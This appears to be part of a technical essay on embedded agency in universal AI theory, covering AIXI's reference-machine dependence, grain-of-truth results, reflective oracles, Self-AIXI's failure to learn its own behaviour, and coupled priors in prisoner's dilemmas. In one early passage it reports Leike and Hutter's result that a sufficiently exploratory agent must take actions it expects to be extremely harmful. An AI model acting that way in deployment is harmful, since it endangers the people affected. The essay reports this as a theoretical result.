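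They also construct an indifference prior for agents that care only about their first m steps. Its machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions. Those bits are random under the prior, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy counts as optimal.

These constructions also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the weights come from the same machine as its own prior. When they come from a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

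More exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, which Meulemans and colleagues mention, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with the dogmatic prior above would then act as if it were in one of the usual environments about once in a hundred draws. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

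Their results are about AIXI, which has beliefs only about environments. An agent with a coupled prior also depends on its machine, which determines whether imitators or opposites of the agent have more weight. On a machine where copying a rule takes 20 bits more than inverting it, the agent initially favours an opposite over an imitator by a million to one. It will correct this if it can watch the other player for long enough, incurring about 20 bits of log loss, but it can't do so in a game played only once.

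### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, which we might still cite as a reason to prefer short programs. The usual account feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine, and these produce short programs more often than long ones. But random bits from almost any other computable source give the same family of priors. With a biased coin, for example, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone.

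Sterkenburg's more important point is that the proof of the mixture's loss bound requires only that the true hypothesis have a positive weight. The weight doesn't have to come from the length of a program, so he concludes that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. A defender can correctly reply that the weights determine the size of the bound, but which hypotheses get small bounds depends on the machine.

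No one can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Every predictor we can run corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so each has a simplicity bias of some kind, and the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until we specify which kind. More data may not settle the choice, because different computable approximations to Solomonoff's method don't always converge to the same predictions, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues.

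This criticism affects the argument for coupling. Replacing each weight w(λ) in a Solomonoff prior over universes with w(π)·w(ν) gives a decoupled prior. This prior still gives every universe a positive weight, so it has a loss bound of the same kind. The guarantee that makes Solomonoff's predictor attractive is therefore no reason to have coupled beliefs. The new bound is −log2 w(π) − log2 w(ν), which exceeds the old one by exactly S. For the two players who both use g, the bounds are about 21,500 bits without coupling and 11,550 with it. On V they are 1,540 and 1,570, so the decoupled prior is slightly better. Coupling lowers the bound when the agent and its world share something that the language doesn't already contain.

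### Bennett's objection

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks AIXI's dependence on its machine is a symptom of a wider mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he writes f1 for a piece of software, f2 for the interpreter that runs it, and f3 for the world in which it pursues its goals. The outcome is f3(f2(f1)), so a claim about the performance of f1 alone leaves out f2, and a different interpreter could make the same code do something else. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland.

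The objection fits the machine V well. The players still have g in common, but it has moved from their programs into the interpreter. If each player's interpreter is a physical thing, such as a brain or a processor, we can count it as part of the player, and the players again share the 10,000 bits. But we need another language to describe the interpreters.

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, therefore starts from the states of the environment instead of programs. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. A body can distinguish only some facts, and these make up its vocabulary. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once, and a policy is a statement that restricts what the agent does. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. Bennett advises choosing the weakest policy that fits the examples,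 because it rules out the least.

He argues that complexity means nothing without a limited vocabulary. Any set of facts is equivalent to a single fact, the set of states in which they all hold, so every behaviour has a description one fact long. On his account, simple policies generalise well in practice because engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which versatile policies have short descriptions.

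The argument works if "equivalent" means "true in the same states". Bennett's formal definition is stricter, since it counts two statements as equivalent only if the same statements contain each of them. Suppose the vocabulary consists of three facts: a, which holds in states 1, 2 and 4; b, which holds in states 1, 3 and 4; and f, which holds in states 1 and 4. Then {a, b} and {f} are true in the same states, but two statements contain {a, b} and four contain {f}, so {f} is weaker. In general, adding a fact to a statement without changing when it is true halves its weakness. Among statements that are true in the same states, the shortest is therefore the weakest, so weakness depends partly on form, although Bennett presents it as a property of function alone.

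Bennett's proof that the weakest policy is the most likely to generalise also assumes that all tasks are equally probable, on the grounds that the environment doesn't favour any goal over another. But the vocabulary defines the tasks, and a distribution that is uniform for one vocabulary generally isn't uniform for another. In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026), Bennett reports that his 2025 doctoral thesis repaired the optimality result. He now calls weakness "freedom" but counts it in the same way, and he accepts that its value changes with the language, so comparisons require one fixed language. He does argue, on physical grounds, that the language should match the distinctions a particular body can make.

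Bennett's experiments support weakness as a practical rule. He reports that in tests on binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies instead of simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. In 2026 he trained generative models on synthetic data in which some outputs were much rarer than others, then tested them on data where all outputs were equally common. Choosing models by freedom instead of by validation score raised the success rate from 32 to 39 per cent. Among models with matched training settings, the gain was about 0.6 of a percentage point. Both experiments fixed the description language beforehand, so they can't show that using weakness avoids having to choose one.

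### Looking for a natural machine

V and the dogmatic machine look contrived, and a rule that excluded such machines would remove much of the problem. Markus Müller, who later developed algorithmic idealism, tried to find one in 2010. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the translators, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. This would have given each machine a natural weight, but no such distribution exists.

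A more modest rule is to start from a reference machine U and accept another machine only if the translators between the two are short in both directions. V fails because the translator for running it on U is about 10,000 bits long. The indifference machine for a lifetime of a million steps also fails, because the translator for running U on it is a million bits long. But the dogmatic machine can pass. If it enforces "do nothing" whenever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, the translator for running U on it is only 10 bits long. The translator in the other direction is also short, because the policy is simple.

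The measured sharing, S, is fairly stable among the machines that pass. If no translator between two of them exceeds 200 bits, S can differ by at most about 600 bits. If Kolmogorov was right that reasonable machines differ by only hundreds of bits, a measured S of 9,950 bits is meaningful, but an S of 50 bits could come from the choice of language.

The rule assumes that U is a natural machine. If we start from V instead, V passes and U fails, because running V on U still takes 10,000 bits. Leike and Hutter therefore object that requiring short translators only moves the choice to the reference machine. Sterkenburg adds that arguments for one "most natural" machine look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which any learning method needs.

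### The world as the reference machine

If the agent is part of its world, the world itself is an obvious candidate for the reference machine. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as an automaton running inside a "universal-local" environment. The environment is universal because it can simulate any algorithm, and local because every part of it follows the same rule and depends at each step only on a finite neighbourhood. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's colour and those of its eight neighbours determine its next colour. The paper uses the environment that runs the agent as the canonical reference machine for measuring complexity.

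Treating the laws of nature as the interpreter ties the description language to something physical that is the same for the agent and its surroundings. Bennett proposes this too, so it answers part of his objection. We can no longer build g into the machine to make the sharing disappear, unless the laws of the world contain g.

The proposal assumes that the world is computationally universal and has definite rules that we could in principle write down. The Game of Life is such a world, but its rules don't specify which cells hold the program, how to count its length, or where to read the output. To run ordinary programs on the grid, we have to set up a pattern of cells that works as a computer. If we don't count that pattern as part of the program, someone could hide g in it. So we still need a convention, although a simple one may be easier to agree on here than for an abstract machine.

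Using the world as the reference machine also changes what we measure, because it has the same effect as conditioning on the laws. The measure then leaves out much of the shared structure that the common-origin argument was about, and keeps what the parts share through their history and contact.

The coupling argument faces a further difficulty because its reference machine defines the agent's own prior. An outside observer who knew the laws could use them to measure how much an agent and its surroundings share. But the agent would have to know the laws before making any observations, and they are among the things it needs the prior to learn.

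## Whether an agent's prior can contain the agent itself

The loss bound of −log w(μ) holds only if the true process μ is among the agent's hypotheses, whatever reference machine the agent uses. For an embedded agent, μ includes the agent itself, including its prior and the calculation it uses to choose actions.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who give positive probability to what the others will really do, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that if such players know the game, repeat it forever and act optimally on their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who expects everyone else's strategy to come from that class.

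Small classes can have this property, but adding a single strategy can remove it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores higher in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until the other player defects or until some round t, which may be infinite, and then defects forever. The best plan against such strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, and this plan is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best plan is no longer in the class. It may be worth cooperating after a round in which both players defected, to find out whether the other will respond, and no strategy in the enlarged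 class does that.

### Why the planner is missing from its own list

A program can approximate each of Solomonoff's hypotheses from below, and it can do the same for their mixture by adding up the weights as it finds them. The predictor, which is this mixture, is therefore one of its own hypotheses. Fitting an agent into its own prior becomes difficult when the agent uses the predictor to choose actions.

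To compare two actions, the agent needs the probability of each percept given the history and the action. This probability is a ratio of two weights, which a program can approximate only from below. As both approximations grow, their ratio can rise or fall, so the calculation may never establish that one action is better. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that an embedded agent that plans with this prior lies outside the class, for the same reasons that AIXI does. Any universe that contains such an agent is therefore missing from the agent's list.

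No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, a short program can run it and always print the symbol to which it gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half.

Adding the missing universe to the list doesn't work either. Let A0 be the agent that plans with the original list, and suppose we add the universe that contains A0. An agent that plans with the longer list weighs one more hypothesis, so it is a different agent, A1. The universe that contains A1 is generally not on the longer list. Giving every program access to a device that solves the halting problem leads to a similar regress. Programs with that device can do A0's calculations, but an agent that plans over all such programs needs a stronger device, and so on forever.

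A universe containing ordinary people or robots may be computable, and if so, Solomonoff's list includes it. The missing universes are those in which an inhabitant plans perfectly using the whole list.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to apply the universal mixture to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its whole history as one sequence drawn from the universal mixture. To predict a percept, it conditions on the history and its latest action, so its actions, like its percepts, change the weights of its hypotheses. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

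Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that an agent like joint AIXI would fail to learn. If its actions came from a policy that a program can approximate from below, the mixture would give positive weight to that policy combined with the environment, and the usual loss bound would apply. But joint AIXI's policy is not guaranteed to be approximable in this way, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

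The joint mixture can provably fail in a very simple environment, which returns each action as the next percept. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the total probability that the mixture assigns to the percepts shrinks towards zero, so its log loss grows without limit. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

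Prediction is harder for the joint mixture because each of its hypotheses must predict the actions too. If a hypothesis combines the copying rule with coin tosses for the actions, the probability it assigns to the history halves with every binary action. Hypotheses that fit the actions better can end up with more weight in the mixture, even if they predict percepts badly.

The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if we rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, the joint mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. So in the copying example, the original mixture does not come to expect the wrong percept. The missing probability is the probability that the history ends. This could still lead to bad choices, since a history that ends brings no further reward.

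The usual assertion about joint AIXI thus remains unproved. An adversary can choose actions that prevent it from learning, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody has shown that it would ever choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments and whether the rescaled mixture can learn environments that involve chance, although they think the latter unlikely. They conjecture that the ordinary mixture has the converse weakness, so that on some histories the joint mixture does better by an unlimited factor. Their theorems all concern prediction, and none addresses another common complaint, that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy.

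### A program that does the opposite

Another approach is to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains the planners that use it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device that makes this possible. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, print 1 with probability greater than p?", where T can toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and always answers no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

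Suppose T has access to its own code. It queries the oracle about whether T prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite, printing 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, T never prints 1, so the answer should have been no.
- If the oracle always answers no, T always prints 1, so the answer should have been yes.
- If the oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time, T prints 1 with probability 0.3. That is below 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered no.
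- If the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, T prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and this is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss. The program that defeats every computable predictor can't defeat the oracle, because the oracle never gives it a definite prediction to contradict.

The oracle must also answer questions about programs that may never print anything. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as if it printed 1 with some probability q between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 the rest of the time. The definition allows any q in this range, but all the oracle's answers about the program must agree with the same q. Another program can find q to any desired accuracy by asking the oracle to compare q with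 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

This freedom also explains why a reflective oracle is weaker than it looks. Consider a program that prints 1 if a certain calculation finishes and runs forever if it doesn't. If the calculation finishes, the oracle must treat the program as printing 1. If it doesn't, the oracle may do the same, and then its answers can't be used to tell whether the calculation finishes. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can reliably use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

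### From single games to learning agents

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano applied the oracle to one-shot games. Later in 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended it to agents that make a sequence of decisions, and in 2016 Leike and colleagues applied it to the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and colleagues listed every program that can query the oracle, and used the oracle to fill in the missing probabilities of those that don't halt. They proved that the Bayesian mixture over this list is itself on the list.

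The agent must still choose an action, which was the step that failed for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Let V(α) and V(β) be the expected rewards of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A program with access to the oracle can print 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2,

which is greater than 1/2 exactly when α is the better action. The agent queries the oracle about this program with p = 1/2, and takes α after a yes and β after a no. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle always answers yes. If the two values are equal, an ordinary program could go on comparing closer and closer approximations forever. The oracle gives an answer anyway, and either action is optimal.

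The best policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle. An environment that contains other such agents is also on the list, so each agent assigns positive probability to an environment that contains agents as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to such agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved this. It did not explicitly define a class of strategies in which one strategy gives every history at least a fixed share of the probability that any other member gives it.

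The obvious candidate, a weighted mixture of all the strategies, isn't a proper strategy because Solomonoff weights add up to less than 1, and the ratios that define its next action are again hard to approximate. Wyeth and colleagues avoid these problems with a program, Q, that has access to its own code. For each possible next action, Q approximates from below the weighted probability of the history followed by that action. It then divides this by the probability that Q itself gives to the history, which it finds by querying the oracle instead of running itself. The resulting strategy gives every history at least its weighted probability under the mixture.

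Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold when each player uses this strategy as its belief about the others. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players know the game and care mainly about the next round, they end up choosing each side about half the time. This randomness arises when the two sides have equal expected value and the oracle breaks the tie. The definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require it.

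Two earlier results had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar proved that several plausible conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold at once. One of them, purity, requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart in the class. The counterpart may take only actions that the randomising strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. The new class violates purity because it contains a strategy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program on the list. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some program on the list, so at some step it takes an action that the opposing strategy never takes at that step.

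Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that if we change the payoffs by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through the programs that don't halt, and can make the two values exactly equal. This is a valid reply to the theorem, but the result then depends on ties that real players could hardly rely on.

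A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The player who wants a match keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always playing heads. The second could also win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. If both have dogmatic priors that make deviation look disastrous, neither ever changes, even though each gives the truth a positive probability.

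Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agents explore. Over time, the probability that each agent's policy is within any fixed margin of its best response approaches 1, even if the agents didn't know at first that there were other players. However, the 2025 proof requires that the prior's weights add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can calculate them to any chosen accuracy. The Solomonoff weights don't meet this condition, so the result needs a different prior from the one that motivated the theory.

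### A predictor that consults itself

In these results, an agent still has separate beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues pose the problem for agents with beliefs about whole universes. They look for a class of universes that contains every computable universe and every universe in which one or more embedded agents, planning with a prior over that same class, interact with a computable environment. The class should include no more uncomputable universes than this requires.

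They first adapt reflective oracles to the task, then propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor (RUI). The RUI is a universal mixture ρ over programs that can query an oracle about ρ. A program can therefore consult the predictor that is predicting it.

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does program T print 1 with probability above p, given history h? | Does the mixture ρ give bit b a probability above p after history h? |
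| Programs that don't halt | Their missing probability goes to 0 or 1 | Their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
| Oracle calls for each bit printed | No limit | A limit that the program calculates before its first call |
| Planning | Exact, with no limit on the horizon | Approximate, a finite number of steps ahead |

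The RUI is closer to Solomonoff's original predictor because it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt. With a reflective oracle, these arbitrary outputs influence the mixture in a way unrelated to simplicity. This does little practical harm because the mixture still has the usual loss bound of −log w(λ) in any universe λ on its list.

Meulemans and colleagues need the limit on oracle calls to prove that a RUI oracle exists. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong without it. Suppose a program M has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture, and all the other programs together contribute 0.4 to the probability that the next bit is 1. M repeatedly queries the oracle about whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 0.45, and prints 1 as soon as the answer is no.

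If the oracle always answers yes, M never prints anything. The probability of a 1 is then 0.4, so the oracle should have answered no. If the oracle ever answers no with positive probability, M eventually gets a no and prints 1. The probability is then 0.5, so the oracle should always have answered yes. No oracle can satisfy both requirements.

Now suppose M can make only one call, and prints nothing if the answer is yes. An oracle that answers yes half the time gives M an even chance of printing 1. The probability is then 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, exactly the value in the question, so a random answer is consistent. Limiting the number of calls makes the mixture's probabilities change gradually with the oracle's answers, whereas unlimited calls would let them jump. A reflective oracle doesn't need the limit, because when calls are unlimited it can always answer yes and treat M, which then never halts,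 as if it had printed 1.

The limit matters for planning because an agent may need infinitely many calls to choose exactly the best action, for example when two actions are tied. Theorem 5.29 of Meulemans and colleagues therefore covers exact planners only for reflective oracles. It shows that a program with such an oracle can carry out the policy of an embedded agent that plans ahead any fixed number of steps or indefinitely. If we combine one or more of these agents with an environment that also uses the oracle, the whole universe is on the agents' list.

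Theorem 5.31 gives a similar result for the RUI. At each time t, the agent plans k steps ahead and may choose an action whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Both k and ε can vary computably with t, as long as ε is never zero. The number of oracle calls then has an upper bound that depends only on k, ε and the numbers of possible actions and percepts. The list again includes universes that contain such agents.

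The coupling theorem holds for programs with any oracle, so an embedded agent can have both a coupled prior and a grain of truth.

### An agent that never learns what it would do

An agent that can predict its own actions might use those predictions to avoid planning. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies that might be its own. For each action it could take now, it calculates the expected reward assuming that it will later act as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this resembles practical learning systems that avoid a computationally intensive search by training a model to imitate the search's results.

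Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would come to behave like AIXI. They assumed that the class of policies the agent considers includes its own, but they didn't construct a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles. Catt and colleagues' argument also needed a technical condition on the agent's beliefs about histories that its policy doesn't produce. They conjectured that every reasonable class would meet this condition, apart perhaps from some exotic cases.

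Theorem 5.33 disproves this conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps k, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and choose a reference machine such that the agent never settles into its best response, even by the standard of its own beliefs. The agent has a grain of truth throughout. The result holds for embedded agents and for Self-AIXI, with any oracle or none. (Meulemans and colleagues credit Wyeth with pointing out the failure of Self-AIXI at about the same time, without a rigorous proof.)

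For example, suppose that every day an agent can either stay outside a room and receive a reward of 0.1, or go in and find a button that gives a reward of 1 if pressed. The agent knows all this, but its prior makes it 99 per cent sure that it would not press the button once inside. If it plans one step ahead, it values going in at 0.01 and stays outside. If it did go in, it would press the button, because one step of planning is enough to see the benefit. But it never goes in, so its predictions about what actually happens are perfect, and it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief about itself.

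An agent that plans two steps ahead would go into the room, because it would compare the actions available inside instead of predicting which one it would take. But for any fixed k, a long enough corridor in front of the button would keep an agent that plans k steps ahead from going in. This construction is similar to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, except that it gives the agent a false belief about its own actions, while theirs gave AIXI a false belief about the environment.

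The failure disappears if the number of planning steps, k, grows without limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that RUI agents approach the best response to their own beliefs as k grows and their error ε shrinks to zero. Those beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### What the oracles cost

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that for each answer, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

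1. Put all the possible questions in a numbered list.
2. At stage k, choose a probability of yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k.
3. Test the choices by running the programs in those questions for k steps, using the chosen answers whenever they query the oracle.
4. If the results are consistent, refine the choices and add the next question. If no refinement works, go back and change an earlier choice.

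Each stage has only finitely many choices, and a consistent infinite series exists because an earlier proof showed that reflective oracles exist. The program therefore changes the choices at any given stage only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

With this oracle, the agents are limit-computable, which is a stronger result than any known for AIXI. According to Wyeth and Hutter, if small errors aren't tolerated, even approximating AIXI by successive guesses may require a device that solves the halting problem. So a class that contains its own planners can produce an agent that is easier to approximate than one that is not part of its world. The class contains every computable environment, and with this oracle all its members are limit-computable.

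The choice of oracle matters because many oracles satisfy the definition. Wyeth and colleagues note that any process is computable with some reflective oracle, so not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. For the RUI, Theorem 5.16 shows that a suitable oracle exists for each prior, but Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether that oracle is unique.

The grain-of-truth results also require all the agents to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for independent agents, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when one agent predicts only itself and an environment without an oracle. With several agents, the shared oracle is common structure that the theory assumes, and it determines how the agents break ties and what they believe about programs that don't halt.

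Besides the shared oracle, the theory assumes unlimited computation. *Embedded Agency* says reflective oracles let us reason about agents in the same way as other parts of the environment, but that the resulting models still have major limitations. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach may be underappreciated, but they consider unlimited computation its main weakness. An agent that can already do any amount of calculation has no reason to build itself a faster processor or look for a better algorithm, so it is unclear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves.

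## What an agent gains by treating itself as evidence

An agent with a coupled prior learns about its environment from its own actions as well as from its percepts. This can improve its predictions and change which action is best.

### Better predictions, on average

Replacing a coupled prior with its decoupled counterpart changes the bound on the agent's total log loss, for actions and percepts together, from −log w(λ) to −log w(π) − log w(ν), a difference of S. Coupling therefore tightens the bound in universes that the coupled prior weights more heavily than the decoupled one does, and loosens it in universes that it weights less. In the example with four universes, if both players are cooperators, the bound is 1.32 bits with coupling and 2 bits without. If the agent is a cooperator and the other player is a defector, the bound is 3.32 bits with coupling and 2 bits without.

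A tighter bound doesn't prove a smaller loss, because a bound can be far above the loss it limits. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a prior can be very strongly coupled and still make exactly the same predictions as its decoupled counterpart.

For example, suppose the agent and another player each toss a coin once. A coin may be fair, biased 3 to 1 towards heads, or biased 3 to 1 towards tails. The agent thinks there is an even chance that both coins are fair. Otherwise both are biased, each in a random direction. These beliefs are coupled, since if the agent learned that its own coin was biased, it would know that the other one was too, and S is 1 bit in every universe with nonzero weight. But a biased coin is as likely to land heads as tails on a single toss if the direction of its bias is unknown. The agent therefore gives each pair of results a probability of 1/4, as it would if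 it treated the coins as independent. If the players toss new coins in each of a thousand rounds, S is 1,000 bits and the predictions are still identical to those for independent coins.

Meulemans and colleagues do prove a result about the average loss. Call the coupled mixture ρ and the decoupled one ρ_d. On a history x, the decoupled mixture loses log ρ(x) − log ρ_d(x) more than the coupled one. If we draw the universe at random according to the coupled prior, x occurs with probability ρ(x), so the average extra loss is

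Σ ρ(x)·log [ ρ(x) / ρ_d(x) ].

This sum is the relative entropy of ρ with respect to ρ_d, which is never negative. (The printed proposition reverses the two mixtures, but its proof gives this order.) In the four-universe example, the extra loss averages about 0.25 bits after one round. It can't exceed 0.28 bits, the average of S, however long the game lasts.

But this average is over universes drawn from the agent's own prior. If we draw them from the decoupled prior instead, the same proof shows that the decoupled mixture predicts better on average. We therefore need a separate reason to think that coupled universes are more likely.

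For universal priors, the two kinds of prediction are closer than S suggests. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares a joint mixture over actions and percepts with a pair of mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. When both use a reflective oracle, the joint mixture includes the pair among its hypotheses, and the pair's hypotheses include the joint mixture's conditional probabilities, so their total log losses differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

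The losses stay close even though S has no upper limit, because an environment may depend on the agent's past actions in any way a program can compute. One of the decoupled agent's hypotheses is that the other player runs whatever subroutine the agent's actions have revealed so far, and this hypothesis predicts almost as well as coupled beliefs do. Wyeth calls the choice between joint and separate beliefs "essentially just an inductive bias".

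An inductive bias can still matter when an agent has little time to learn. Meulemans and colleagues expect coupling to be most useful in situations an agent has never faced before. If two programs built on the same model enter an unfamiliar kind of negotiation, each can use its own inclinations to predict the other's behavior before either has made an offer.

### One round against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players move at the same time. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, knows this, and cares only about its own payoff.

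Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defection is the rational choice in classical game theory. But two copies of a deterministic program make the same choice in the same situation, so they get either 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action whose occurrence would be the best news. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and let q be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoffs are:

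- Cooperating: 2p + 0·(1 − p) = 2p
- Defecting: 3q + 1·(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

The agent should therefore cooperate when p − q is greater than 1/2. Against an exact copy, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The rule also covers players who are merely similar. In the four-universe example, if we ignore the 1 per cent of moves that are out of character, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. With a decoupled prior, p equals q, and defecting is always better by 1. Evidential reasoning does not inherently favor cooperation. If we swap the weights so that the players probably have opposite types, p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, so defecting is worth 2.6 and cooperating only 0.4.

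In this example, the agent loses its reason to cooperate after one round. Suppose both players cooperate, and the agent again cares only about its next payoff. The agent is now almost sure that the other player is a cooperator, whatever the agent does next. With the out-of-character moves included, p is about 0.988 and q is 0.980. The expected payoff is 1.98 for cooperating and 2.96 for defecting, so the agent defects. Its own move was useful evidence only while it was uncertain about the other player. The agent also lacks a grain of truth, because none of the four universes contains an agent that deliberately cooperates once and then defects.

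### A link that lasts

Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior under which the agent's moves remain informative. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has the usual motive for cooperating in repeated games, which is fear of retaliation. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same list of deterministic policies. After any history, some policies on the list would cooperate next and others would defect, so past moves are never enough to predict the next one with certainty.

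If the other player is a copy, its move always matches the agent's, whereas if it is an independent draw, the agent's move gives no evidence about the other player's move. So p − q equals the agent's current probability that it is facing a copy, and the agent cooperates as soon as this probability exceeds one half.

The two agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from the list defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the agent cooperates if

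α > m_k / (1 + m_k).

Suppose α is 0.1, and m_k starts at 1 and moves half of the remaining distance towards 0.05 each round. The probability of a copy then rises from 10 per cent in the first round to 17, 28, 40 and 50.4 per cent in the next four. The agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from the fifth on. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever.

So the outcome depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large value, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But that comparison is between single universes, and α is the combined weight of all the universes with copies. As with the shared subroutine, there are more universes with different agents, which roughly cancels the advantage of the shorter description. α then depends on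 how many more bits it takes to specify "the same policy again" than "another policy". If the difference is 5 bits, α is about 0.03, and the agents in the example never cooperate.

### Embedded equilibria

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed strategy, the others' strategies would stay the same, which an agent with coupled beliefs need not accept. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

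1. Each agent's policy has the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, when the agent treats each of its actions as evidence.
2. Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for the histories that its policy and its environment really produce.

The agent also needs beliefs about the consequences of actions it will never take, which means conditioning on events of probability zero. The same difficulty arose in the example of the five and ten dollars. While the agents are still learning, Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have positive probability. For an exact equilibrium, they let the probabilities of the actions never taken shrink to zero and use the limit of the conditional beliefs.

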